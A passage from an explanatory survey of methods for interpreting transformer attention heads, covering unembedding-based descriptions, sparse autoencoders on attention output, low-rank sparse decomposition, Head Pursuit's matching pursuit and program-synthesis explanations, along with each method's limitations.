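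They also tried to describe each head by the words whose unembedding vectors lie closest to the subspace it writes to. Many of these words are political for head 10.6 and personal pronouns for head 9.4. But when they ran the model on ordinary web text, they found no meaningful patterns in the words the heads promoted. A head may be able to promote political words without often doing so. All these tests used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and shared key and value weights in newer models make hubs harder to identify.

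### Sparse autoencoders on attention output

Researchers can also look for operations in what attention layers write on real text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each output from a large set of directions:

output ≈ f₁ d₁ + f₂ d₂ + f₃ d₃ + …

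Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt output and the total size of the strengths f, so only a few strengths are above zero at any position. Researchers can then read the passages where a direction is active and try to name it. Unlike singular vectors, these directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the output has dimensions. They can therefore separate operations that a singular value decomposition would mix.

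The autoencoder learns only from the text it receives, so it will miss an operation that the text never triggers. Franco and colleagues add that these networks take substantial resources to train and do not use the model's weights. A direction in a layer's output may also come from several heads, so it would not belong to any one row of a map.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) addresses the last problem by replacing the attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which writes along one direction and is active only occasionally. Some of them are narrower versions of induction heads and successor heads, and a group in Llama-3.1-8B handles particular arithmetic operations. However, a researcher who wants a map of the original model still has to trace each small head back to the original heads it came from.

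Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, use the directions that the model already has for its vocabulary instead of training a dictionary. They use matching pursuit, which picks the token direction that accounts for the largest share of a head's output over many samples, removes that part and repeats (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026). They then rank heads by how well these directions fit a concept such as colours or numbers. Editing about 1% of the heads was enough to strengthen or suppress a concept in the model's output. The method needs a concept but no list of source and target pairs, so it can find a head that writes about colours in response to many different inputs. It cannot by itself show what the head responds to.

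Most of these methods produce an English description, which can be convincing even when it is wrong. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) instead uses a short computer program that predicts where a head attends. Researchers can substitute the program for the head's own attention and measure how much the model's performance falls. The model performed better with the best-fitting programs than with the same heads removed. The programs cover all heads, including those the model doesn't need for its predictions, but they don't describe what a head writes.
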